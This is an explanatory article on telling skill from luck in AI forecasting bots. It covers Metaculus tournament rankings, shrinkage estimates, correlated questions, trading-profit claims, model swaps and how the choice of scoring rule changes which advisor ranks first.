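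These scores don't reliably rank the top ten bots against each other. GreeneiBot2, in first place, finished five points per question ahead of jonahSingerbot, in tenth. If their luck was independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.0 points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. GreeneiBot2's lead over mmBot is 5.7 points, or 2.1 standard errors, which would pass the usual test on its own. But ten bots make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would pass by luck. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections that *evalci* offers, would require the largest gap to reach about 3.3 standard errors. Metaculus also concluded that none of the ten clearly stood out. Comparing the bots question by question might separate a few of them, but someone choosing an advisor from this table has little reason to prefer first place to fourth.

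Large tournaments can even favor worse forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In head-to-head contests, the more accurate contestant usually won. For example, a contestant with errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 15 about three-quarters of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

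This happened because the best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Contestants with larger errors scored worse on average, but their scores were more spread out. There were so many of them that a few, by luck, erred mostly in the direction of what occurred. The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate. He also assumed that contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. His result is best read as a warning about crowded leaderboards with very good forecasters at the top, and AI forecasting leaderboards are becoming like this.

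### Regression to the mean and shrinkage

The winner of the coin contest should expect to call five of the next ten tosses correctly. A leading bot's score came partly from skill and partly from luck, so next season it will probably do better than average but worse than it did this season. This is called regression to the mean. It happens even if the bot, the questions and the competition stay exactly the same, so a fall in a winner's score doesn't show that the bot has got worse.

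Shrinkage corrects for this in advance by moving each observed score towards the group average:

estimated skill = group average + w × (observed score − group average)

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Here t is the standard deviation of true skill among the advisors. The weight w is near 0 for a very short record and approaches 1 as the record grows. It also depends on t. Among coin tossers, t is zero, so w is zero and each tosser's estimated skill is the group average.

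In the manager's case, suppose s is still 0.2, advisors of this kind average 0.18, and t is 0.02. Then s²/t² is 100, so an advisor needs to answer 100 questions before its own record gets half the weight.

| Advisor | Questions | Observed Brier score | Weight w | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| B | 120 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.164 |
| C | 40 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.166 |

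B overtakes C after shrinkage, with the lower average, because 120 good results are harder to get by luck than 40 very good ones. The margin is tiny, however, and depends on the assumptions. If the group averaged 0.16 instead of 0.18, C would stay just ahead, at 0.151 to B's 0.155. The calculation also assumes that all three advisors faced equally hard questions.

The manager can get both of the assumed figures from a leaderboard with many advisors. She can read the group average directly. To get t², she can take the variance of the advisors' average scores and subtract their average squared standard error, because the variation not due to luck should be due to skill.

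Metaculus's ranking by total score treats short records more bluntly, by counting skipped questions as zero. In the spring, a bot called futuresearch answered 51 of 297 questions and finished 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. The ranking in effect gave that average a weight of 17%, regardless of how much bots differ in skill. This rule encourages developers to have their bots answer every question, but it doesn't give a good estimate of futuresearch's accuracy.

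### Ten questions about one election

Every calculation so far has treated questions as independent. Suppose C answered ten questions about one election, such as who would win, by how much, and which states each party would carry. C probably got most of them wrong if the polls were off in one direction, and most of them right if it had a lucky hunch about the winner. So the ten results contain less information than ten results from unrelated events.

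When questions come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or 1.8. If C's whole record of 40 questions came from four elections like this, it would be worth about seven questions, and C's standard error would rise from 0.032 to 0.074.

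The effect is large in ordinary tests of language models. Miller examines MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for this repetition makes the standard error 1.9 times as large, so the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages triples the standard error, so the test provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

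Metaculus tries to account for this by giving some related questions less weight in its bot tournament. Without the weights, the top ten bots in the spring would have been the same, but eighth and tenth place would have been swapped. The weights can't account for every link, though, because a war or a market crash can decide dozens of questions that looked unrelated when they opened, and all the questions of one season resolve within a few months. So the 1,650 questions calculated above are a minimum.

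Comparisons between bots can also depend on each other. The bot with higher reasoning effort won in all eight pairs that Metaculus ran. If the pairs were independent, the probability of this happening by luck would be 0.4%. But Metaculus points out that all eight pairs answered the same questions, so a season whose questions happened to suit careful reasoning would have helped the higher-effort bot in every pair.

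### What trading profits show

Some developers cite financial returns instead of scores. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Another founder described beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander says the stock market result could be luck, but he believes both founders.

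The first claim, if accurate, would be very hard to explain by luck alone. In a market with fair prices, a trader with no edge has an expected final wealth equal to their starting wealth, whatever the strategy. The chance of turning $35 into $2 million therefore can't exceed 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck would be a poor explanation if a few hundred people had tried, but if a million had tried, all betting as boldly as possible, up to about 17 could be expected to succeed without any skill. The calculation also assumes that nobody added money along the way, and the founder's word is the only evidence for the figures. For the second claim, Alexander gives neither the period nor the size of the swings, so his report isn't enough to calculate a standard error.

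A real trading edge doesn't necessarily mean that a system's forecasts are accurate across the board. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market and found it slightly less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. A trader could therefore make money by using such a system only where it adds something to the price, but a manager relying on a single source would do better with the market price than with the system's forecasts.

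*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) tests for luck directly, using about 1.7 million accounts on decentralized prediction markets. It compares each account's profit with what the account would have made if the direction of its trades had been random. The test classes 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and 29.0% as lucky ones, so roughly nine in ten of the accounts that made money did no better than luck could explain. Some of the "skilled" accounts must be lucky too, because the test's 5% threshold lets through up to one in twenty unskilled accounts. The test also can't distinguish good forecasting from faster news or inside information.

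Public trading contests for AI systems have mostly been too short to tell skill from luck. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000. Nof1 warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck. The blog post *Zero alpha* reports that DeepSeek and Qwen had more than doubled their money by about 27 October. Its author had planned to point out that random trading could easily do the same. A week later the gains had nearly gone. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen, $10,489 for DeepSeek and between $4,126 and $5,799 for the other four.

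Historical simulations allow many more trials. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-size models through three periods of the American stock market, for a total of 91 runs, and showed them each headline only after its publication. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model trades better.

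Wang then estimated each run's alpha, the return left over for skill in choosing after subtracting what came from holding stocks in general or particular styles of stock. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A year of trading measures alpha with a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so by the formula above, an agent with a true edge of 5 points a year would need about 16 years to show it. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also compared each run with random versions of itself, in which every purchase or sale was replaced with a random stock from the same sector. Seven runs beat 95% of their random versions, where luck alone would produce four or five, but six runs did worse than 95% of theirs. A company could make these agents look skilled by publishing only its seven best runs.

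These were general models with a plain prompt, so a specialized system might still have an edge, but results from agents trading real money are no more encouraging. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two fleets, one of 3,505 user-funded accounts and one of more than 500 user-created agents. Neither showed any edge in predicting which way prices would move. With thousands of agents trading, some will have made large profits anyway, and their owners are most likely to talk about it.

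## Whether skill lasts and whether it is still the same advisor

After the correction for luck, B looked slightly more accurate than C. But that estimate describes B as it was when it answered its 120 questions, and the manager needs to know how well B will answer the next one.

Persistence is the degree to which advisors who did well in one period also do well in the next. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between advisors' scores in the two periods, which is 1 if the scores line up perfectly and 0 if the earlier scores are no help in predicting the later ones. Luck lowers this correlation even when skill stays the same. If all the advisors answer equally many questions in each period,

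correlation of scores = w × correlation of true skill

where w is the weight from the shrinkage formula. With the figures the manager assumed, w is 0.5 for a record of 100 questions. So even if nobody's skill changed between two seasons of 100 questions, the scores would have a correlation of only 0.5. A low correlation alone doesn't prove that skill has faded.

The correlation measures relative persistence, or whether advisors keep their positions relative to one another, so it doesn't change if they all improve by the same amount. Absolute persistence is whether an advisor stays as accurate as it was. The manager needs to know about relative persistence to choose among A, B and C, and about absolute persistence to decide how much to trust a forecast of 55%.

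Whether an advisor's absolute level of skill lasts is hard to measure in live tournaments because the questions change. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, the best bot team's average score fell from 62 to 29, on a scale where a forecast of 50% gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100. Metaculus had deliberately asked more uncertain questions in the fourth quarter, and it believes the bots had actually become more skilled.

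### Forecasters and fund managers

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts in people comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in an American intelligence research agency's tournament on forecasting world events. After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, the original superforecasters, in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they stayed well ahead of the other volunteers in later years. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) puts the year-to-year correlation of individual accuracy at about 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2%. Since luck lowers the correlation of scores, the correlation of true skill was probably higher. But the project had also given the superforecasters better teammates, which may have helped them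 keep their lead.

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared ways of spotting good forecasters over two seasons of another geopolitical tournament. While records were short, psychological measures such as intelligence tests helped predict who would do well. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the stronger predictor. The Forecasting Research Institute has since developed a proficiency test intended to find good forecasters before they have long records.

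Mutual funds are the standard contrasting case. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, ranked American stock funds by their returns in one year and compared their returns in the next. The data covered 1962 to 1993 and included funds that had since closed. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 8 percentage points in the following year, but most of that gap can be explained without persistent skill. The kinds of stocks the funds held accounted for 4.6 points. Many winners happened to own shares that had recently risen, and such shares tend to keep rising for a while. Differences in fees and trading costs explained another 1.7 points. Most of the remaining persistence was continued poor performance by the worst funds.

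*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) compared the results of real funds from 1984 to 2006 with those of simulated funds whose managers had no skill. Few real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover the funds' costs.

Competition explains much of the difference between forecasters and funds. When a fund manager finds a profitable strategy, other investors copy it, and prices move until the profit disappears. Election questions don't get harder when someone learns to answer them. An AI advisor's trading returns may therefore shrink even if its forecasting skill doesn't. Alexander asked the founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million whether it could multiply its money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because the system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar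 systems were now competing for the rest.

### A frozen model among improving rivals

A model that its developer leaves unchanged should be the ideal case of lasting skill, since it doesn't get tired, bored or complacent. Metaculus has come close to testing this. Since 2024 it has entered its own bots in each tournament, using nearly the same short prompt for all of them but a different model for each. The table shows the place reported by Metaculus for the bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside the place of the best in-house bot each season.

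| Season | Bots | GPT-4o bot | Best in-house bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 4th | 4th (GPT-4o) |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 17th | 6th (o1-preview) |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 44th | 1st (o1) |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 82nd | 2nd (o3) |
| Fall 2025 | 134 | – | 10th (a version with extra research) |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | – | 18th (GPT-5.1, high effort) |

GPT-4o fell from near the top of the tournament to near the bottom in nine months, most likely because the other developers had moved to better models. Someone who had chosen the GPT-4o bot because it placed fourth would have ended up with one of the weakest advisors in the tournament, although the bot may have been about as accurate as when they chose it.

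The GPT-4o bot is an imperfect control. Metaculus changed its news source after the first season and adjusted its prompt when numeric and multiple-choice questions arrived in 2025, and OpenAI altered the underlying model several times without changing its name. Rankings also depend on who enters. New bots start with zero points, in the middle of the ranking, so each late entrant pushes down every bot with a negative total. Counted from the bottom, the move from 44th to 82nd is a slight rise, from second-last to fifteenth-last. An in-house bot that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved less regularly, from 13th to 42nd, 34th and 54th.

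Human experts can fall in the rankings in the same way. In the first two quarters of 2025, each of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but by summer 2026 only four did, according to Wilson. The Pros probably hadn't become worse, and Metaculus thinks they had improved with practice.

### How models age

A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its training data stop at a cutoff date. A model from 2024 that has no access to news doesn't know who has won an election since. Daily Oracle is a benchmark that draws its questions from daily news. Metaculus, in a synthesis of research on AI forecasting, reports that the models' performance on it declined over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

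Those figures come from a backtest, so they may exaggerate how much a model's skill declines over time. Its training data may have included answers to the older questions, which would inflate its scores on them.

A model being a year older can matter much less when it has a good news search. OpenAI's o3 was clearly the best model among Metaculus's in-house bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the o3 bot still came fourth of 65, averaging 8.5 points per question, while the much newer GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 8.6. Both bots received the same kind of current news. Among all 173 entrants, though, the o3 bot finished outside the top twenty, as did all but one of Metaculus's other in-house bots.

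The manager can therefore treat the two kinds of ageing differently. If A runs on an old model but reads current customs notices, its forecasts may be nearly as good as before. But she would still lose by staying with it if her competitors had moved to something better.

### Named bots from season to season

Some names stay near the top of a leaderboard even though developers rarely leave their systems unchanged. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus awarded its top five prizes to pgodzinai, MWG, GreeneiBot2, manticAI and histerio, in that order. In spring 2026, GreeneiBot2 came first, manticAI fourth and pgodzinai seventh among 173 bots. If places were random, each entrant would have about a 6% chance of reaching the top ten, so we would expect only 0.3 of the five to be there, rather than three. This is much better evidence of persistence than any single season's ranking.

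The order within the leading group was far less stable. Excluding Metaculus's own bots, the winners were pgodzinai in the last quarter of 2024, manticAI in the first quarter of 2025, Panshul42 in the second, and GreeneiBot2 in spring 2026, when Panshul42 finished outside the top ten. This would be expected if the leading developers are clearly better than the rest but close to each other. The past results in these tables are therefore a much more reasonable basis for making a shortlist than for picking the winner.

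Developers who quit make the evidence harder to interpret. MWG came second in two successive tournaments in 2024, and histerio came third and then fifth, but neither was in the top ten in spring 2026. They may have fallen behind or stopped entering. Of the 19 developers who answered a survey after the second quarter of 2025, ten had not taken part in the previous quarter. Wilson and Bash, who analyzed the first quarter of 2025 for Metaculus, quote a developer who gave up after nine months because a one-line request to a leading model worked better than their own system. If developers who do badly tend to leave, a correlation calculated only from those who stay gives an incomplete picture of how reliable a good season is. Carhart avoided this problem by including funds that had closed.

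The Metaculus Cup allows a comparison over a shorter period. In early July 2026, four of the spring Cup's top ten were also in the top ten of the unfinished summer Cup: two people, benshindel and MarcosO, and two AI systems, manticAI and laertes. In the spring, 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. If each season's top ten were drawn at random from a group of that size, about two names would appear in both lists on average, and four or more would do so about 7% of the time. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence that skill persists. Preseen-Chestnut came fifth in the spring bot tournament but was 40th in the summer Cup when Alexander wrote about it, which is also hard to interpret because each Cup has only about fifty questions.

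Results from different contests are useful too, because an advisor is less likely to be lucky in all of them. Cassi AI's systems did well in the spring bot tournament, the summer Cup and ForecastBench, but all three results come from 2026, so they can't show whether the developer will still be good in 2028.

### What carries the record

When a named advisor keeps its rank, the cause could be its model, its harness, its sources or the people who choose them. Metaculus's tournaments include several pairs of bots that differ mainly in one of these. The table gives the difference in average peer score for five pairs.

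| What differed | Season | Points per question |
|---|---|---|
| June or October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Q4 2024 | 13.5 |
| Harness around GPT-4o: Metaculus's or twsummerbot's | Q1 2025 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.1 at standard or high reasoning effort | Spring 2026 | 6.8 |
| Harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro: Metaculus's or TomL2bot's | Q2 2025 | 4.9 |
| News search for DeepSeek-R1: AskNews or Perplexity's Sonar Pro | Spring 2026 | 0.2 |

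The figures are only roughly comparable because the fields of competitors differed. Still, the top ten bots in spring 2026 were only 5.7 points apart, and a change of model version, harness or reasoning effort can move an advisor's score by more than that.

The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a particular problem for anyone who keeps records by name. Anthropic gave them the same name, and Metaculus ran them with the same prompt, but the June version was the worst of Metaculus's four in-house bots and the October version was the second best. Averaging their results into one record would have given an inaccurate picture of both.

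Metaculus at first concluded that the model mattered most. Its own simple bots did well whenever they used the newest model, and few other developers beat a simple bot with the same model. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the winner, Panshul42, used several models and a much more elaborate research process, but its lead over Metaculus's simple o3 bot was small enough to be luck.

The bot twsummerbot was an exception, coming eighth, ninth and eighth in the first three tournaments. In the third it ran on GPT-4o, the same model as Metaculus's own bot, which came 44th. The confidence intervals for the two bots' scores don't overlap. Wilson and Bash report that twsummerbot let the model choose which tools to call. So a good harness kept an ageing model competitive for at least one season. But Wilson and Bash picked this pair because the difference was so large, and most prize winners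 gained much less from their harnesses.

By late 2025, when nearly everyone used a leading model, Metaculus found that the choice of harness made a much larger difference than before. This is partly because a model that all the entrants share can't explain differences between them, however much it contributes to their accuracy. But the harnesses had also become better at using the models. Metaculus calculates that the five best bots with elaborate harnesses in the fall of 2025 beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good harness was equivalent to roughly nine months of progress in models. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because it comes from the five most successful harnesses and some of their success was luck.

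Search providers have been the most interchangeable part of an AI advisor. AskNews looked best in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter it was best for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while one of Perplexity's services was best for DeepSeek-R1, and in spring 2026 Perplexity was ahead by a quarter of a point. Metaculus's synthesis found no provider with a consistent lead over three seasons. But it also reports that when Bridgewater's researchers removed search entirely from their system in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as large, and so much worse. An advisor that changes its search provider is therefore probably still much the same advisor, unless the new connection fails without anyone noticing.

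Small changes to a prompt are harder to judge, and a developer can't be sure that an apparent improvement is a real one. For the fall of 2025, Metaculus entered GPT-4.1 with a prompt it had optimized to agree with the site's community forecasts. The bot averaged 2.8 points over about 350 questions, while the same model with the ordinary prompt averaged 4.7. Higher reasoning effort has also had mixed results. It helped consistently in spring 2026, but in the second quarter of 2025 o3 did worse at high effort than at the standard setting.

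### What counts as the same advisor

If every change to a model or prompt, however small, created a new advisor, hardly any advisor would have a record. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season, and the best ones do, so even one season's average may describe several systems. Panshul42's developer replaced his research method and one of his models partway through the season he won. The team behind manticAI told Wilson and Bash that it had tested and made small improvements throughout the first quarter of 2025, and that it planned to replace OpenAI's o3-mini with its own models.

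A more practical test is whether the likely difference in accuracy between two versions is small compared with the differences between the advisors on offer. If it is, the versions can share a record. A change of news supplier usually passes this test, while a new model or a lower reasoning setting does not. The result also depends on which advisors are being compared. A five-point change hardly matters to someone choosing between a leading bot and one that trails it by thirty points, but it could reverse a choice between two bots in the top ten.

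The Metaculus community forecast is an extreme case because it combines the predictions of whoever is active on the site, so its members change constantly. Yet it would have ranked in the top ten on the site over every two-year period since 2016. Its record belongs to a method of combining forecasts and a site that keeps attracting good forecasters, both of which have outlasted any particular group of members.

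### A model swapped last week

Suppose B averaged 0.15 on 120 questions over two years, all with one model, and its developer replaced that model last week. A and C have not changed. Under the earlier assumptions, the manager estimated true skill at 0.173 for A, 0.164 for B and 0.166 for C.

She now needs to know how much of B's skill came from things the swap left unchanged. Let k be the share of the variation in skill among advisors that comes from their developers, including their harnesses, sources and judgment, and suppose the rest comes from the models. The old record is evidence only about the developer's part, so its weight falls from w to k × w. If k is one half, the weight falls from 0.55 to 0.27, and her estimate for B becomes 0.172. B drops from first place to a near tie with A, and C becomes the best choice. B would keep its lead over C only if k were above about 0.87.

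The swap also makes her less certain of B's skill. The standard deviation of her estimate rises from about 0.013 to 0.019. It would be 0.020 for an advisor with no record, so two years of results now reduce her uncertainty only slightly.

This calculation assumes that the new model is average for such advisors, which may underrate B. Developers usually replace a model because they expect the next one to be better, and over time newer models have been better. Progress is uneven, though. In spring 2026, GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.1 at standard reasoning effort and lower at high effort, and neither difference was large enough to rule out luck. B's forecasts may well have improved last week, but the manager has lost most of her evidence about how good they are.

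B's developer could reply that she should judge the team instead of any one version of its system, since no version lasts long enough to build a two-year record. A team that chooses models carefully and tests every change may go on producing good versions. Results from the Metaculus tournaments support this. The developers of GreeneiBot2 and pgodzinai were among the leaders in both 2024 and 2026, although the whole field changed models in between. In late 2024, pgodzinai combined forecasts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By spring 2026, the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey were all using GPT-5.2 or later.

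The reply is weaker for B than for those developers because B's whole record comes from one model. To learn whether a team handles new models well, the manager should count how many times it has changed models, since extra questions answered with the same model add little. A developer with 300 scored questions across four models has shown its judgment four times, while B's developer has shown it once.

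A team, like a fund, can also lose its advantage when others adopt its method. Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten in five tournaments in a row with little more than a simple prompt and the latest model. In early 2025 many competitors avoided the best models because of their cost. By that fall, 34 of 39 developers in Metaculus's survey were using a leading model. The next spring no in-house bot reached the top ten, even though Metaculus hadn't lost any skill.

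The manager's best remedy is to ask B's developer to run the old and new versions on the same open questions. If their scores differ from question to question about as much as those of the bot team and the Pros did in spring 2026, the sample-size formula gives about 100 questions to detect a real difference of five points, and about 14 to detect one as large as the gap between the two Claude versions. FutureEval opened about 23 questions a week that spring. At that rate, a serious fault could show up soon after the first few dozen outcomes arrived, but detecting a five-point decline would take more than a month of questions and then a wait for the answers. Because she has to decide about the tariff this week, before the results come in, she could also ask the developer for the old version's forecast, since that version has the two-year record.

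## When the ranking depends on how accuracy is measured

B had a slight lead over C after the correction for luck and before B's developer changed the model. That lead also depended on measuring accuracy with the Brier score, and C might have been ahead under another reasonable measure.

Method variance means differences in measured accuracy that come from the measurement method, not the advisors. The idea comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call every test a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the intended trait and the procedure used to measure it. In one of their examples, a 1937 study of drives in animals, scores depended more on the apparatus than on the drive. Hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger on the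 wheel and hunger in an obstruction box, where the animal has to cross a barrier, had a correlation of only 0.48.

Unlike the effect of luck, method variance doesn't shrink as the record gets longer. If a leaderboard contains only yes-or-no questions, adding a thousand more would show more precisely which advisor is best at answering them, but not which is best at estimating a price.

### Two proper rules, two winners

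Suppose the manager asks A and B how likely each of ten deliveries is to arrive on time. A says 99% every time and B says 80%. Nine of the ten arrive on time.

| Advisor | Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.098 | −0.47 |
| B | 80% | 0.100 | −0.36 |

A has the better Brier score and B has the better log score. The averages would be the same if 900 of 1,000 deliveries arrived on time, so more deliveries of this kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the two scores.

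Both advisors are wrong about how often deliveries arrive on time. A's forecast is nine percentage points too high and B's is ten too low, so A does better under the Brier score, which depends on the size of that gap. B does better under the log score, which depends on the ratio between the forecast and true probabilities. A gave late deliveries a tenth of their true probability, while B gave them twice their true probability. The two scores rank A and B differently whenever between 89.5% and 93.4% of deliveries arrive on time.

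An advisor that forecast 90% would have beaten both under either rule. The same forecast is best under every proper rule, but different proper rules can rank the advisors that miss it differently.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found a similar split among real AI forecasters. They trained five versions of one model, rewarding each under a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 questions about news events. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the version trained on the log score. The log-trained version had the best log score, −0.513 against −0.519 for the Brier-trained version. Margins this small can easily be luck. When the researchers retrained these two versions three times with different random seeds, the log-trained version had slightly better average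 scores under both rules.

### One forecast or several

Because a model's forecasts vary from run to run, Turtel and colleagues collected five per question from each version and compared three ways of scoring them.

| What they scored | Version with the best Brier score | Version with the best log score |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast per question | Beta(2,8)-trained | Beta(2,8)-trained |
| The median of five forecasts | Brier-trained | Brier-trained |
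| All five forecasts, each scored separately | Brier-trained | Log-trained |

Beta(2,8) is a proper scoring rule that gives most weight to errors at low probabilities. The winning margins were again tiny, but how the forecasts were combined had larger effects. Taking the median improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.187 to 0.179, while one of the trained versions improved by less than 0.001. A median cancels errors that vary from run to run, but not errors the model makes every time.

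The manager should therefore compare advisors in the way she plans to use them. If she will ask each one once, she should use the single-forecast scores. If she will ask five times and take the median, a noisy advisor may be better.

### Missing answers

Few advisors answer every question, so the organizers have to decide how to score skipped questions. Metaculus's totals count each one as zero, which is why futuresearch finished 41st despite its high average. Another bot, winstonBot, answered 137 questions and finished 21st, although Metaculus notes that its average was also good enough for the top five. ForecastBench, according to Dominus, requires forecasts on 95% of questions and enters 50% for any that are missing.

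Scoring a skipped question as zero hurts good advisors and helps bad ones. Skipping a question loses about 15 points for an advisor that averages 15 and gains about 15 for one that averages −15. Ranking by average score on answered questions avoids this, but it rewards an advisor for skipping questions it would do badly on.

The choice between total and average score affects Metaculus's spring ranking of individual Pros and bots, which used the 99 questions open to both. By total score, nine Pros and GreeneiBot2 took the top ten places. Preseen-Chestnut, which had answered only 71 of the questions, came 15th. If Metaculus had ranked the same leading entrants by average score, Preseen-Chestnut would have been fifth and GreeneiBot2 would have dropped out of the top ten. The other nine would still have been Pros. Pros did better as individuals by either measure, but the best bot changes from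 GreeneiBot2 to Preseen-Chestnut when the average is used.

### Difficulty and linked questions

ForecastBench stopped using the plain Brier score because its entrants answer different sets of questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. It now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. Dominus found that for market questions on the main leaderboard, this estimate is the Brier score of the market price.

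Such an adjustment could reverse the manager's first table. Suppose she looks up how well market prices did on each advisor's past questions.

| Advisor | Average Brier score | Market's average on the same questions | Difference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.12 | +0.01 |

C has the best raw score only because it had the easiest questions, and it did worse than the market on them.

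The institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The adjustment is worth making, but it can overcorrect. On ForecastBench, when the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07, so subtracting the full 0.10 overstates the skill of anyone who answered hard questions. Dominus calculates that the overcorrection made almost no difference to the superforecasters' score.

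Adjusted scores can also change when the forecasts haven't. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index fell because ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions before converting scores to the index, and that average had risen. Anyone comparing the two scores could have wrongly concluded that the superforecasters had become less accurate.

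Ranking forecasters before all their questions have resolved can favor those who give higher probabilities. In an analysis from September 2024, Metaculus imagines 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. A question can resolve Yes early, but it can resolve No only at the end. After a year about two have resolved, both Yes, so a forecaster who said 50% on every question leads one who correctly said 20%. After ten years the order has reversed, with a Brier score of 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.16 for the second (lower is better). Metaculus therefore left out questions that had resolved early.

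The ranking also depends on how much weight related questions get. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so that three related questions count as one and a half. When it applied its weights to the unfinished tournament, its own GPT-4o bot rose from 13th to sixth, partly because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted for less. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of judgment. It took the large changes in rank as a sign of how much noise remained after more than 100 questions.

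### Question formats and winning margins

The spring comparison between the Pro team and the bot team looks different when Metaculus divides it by question format.

| Format | Questions | Bot team's average head-to-head score, spring 2026 | Same, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 63 | −2.5 | −14.8 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.0 | −32.9 |
| Numeric | 21 | +3.5 | −23.2 |

The bots trailed on binary and multiple-choice questions and led on numeric ones. At these averages, the bots would have led by about half a point in a tournament with equal numbers of binary and numeric questions. But the samples are small. With the standard deviation of 18 points calculated earlier, the standard error for 21 questions is about 4 points, so the bots' lead on numeric questions could easily be luck. They also had no such lead a year earlier, when numeric questions were their second-worst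 format.

Counting wins gives another result, because the Pros won 64% of the questions but by smaller margins on average than the bots did. If the Pros' average winning margin was 10 points, the bots' must have been about 14 for the Pros' overall lead to be only 1.25. The number of wins is more useful to someone who wants the better answer to a typical question, and the average is more useful to someone whose losses add up over many questions.

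The choice of question set can determine whether an advisor beats the market. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.075 for Bridgewater's system and 0.097 for the market. Without seeing the market price, the system still scored 0.085. On the 1,610 questions the researchers collected themselves, the market did better, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126.

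### Two benchmarks and four dates

The choice of method also affects forecasts of AI progress. Before the summer 2026 results, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute both extended past trends to estimate when AI would match the best human forecasters.

| Benchmark and measure | Projected date |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, Brier score, October 2025 | November 2026 |
| ForecastBench, Brier score, later update | March 2027 |
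| ForecastBench, Brier Index, same update | May 2027 |
| FutureEval, peer score | June 2027 |

The projected date for reaching the human level moved from March to May 2027 only because the scale changed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* calls this shift a "modeling artifact". The Brier Index is a nonlinear function of the Brier score, so a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other, and straight lines fitted on the two scales reach the human level at different times. Forecasters rank the same on both scales.

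Metaculus attributes part of the gap between the two benchmarks to their methods. FutureEval gives the models current news and combines five forecasts from each. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, gives its baseline models no news, and takes one forecast from each. The gap may also be mostly noise, since the 95% interval around the November 2026 estimate ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

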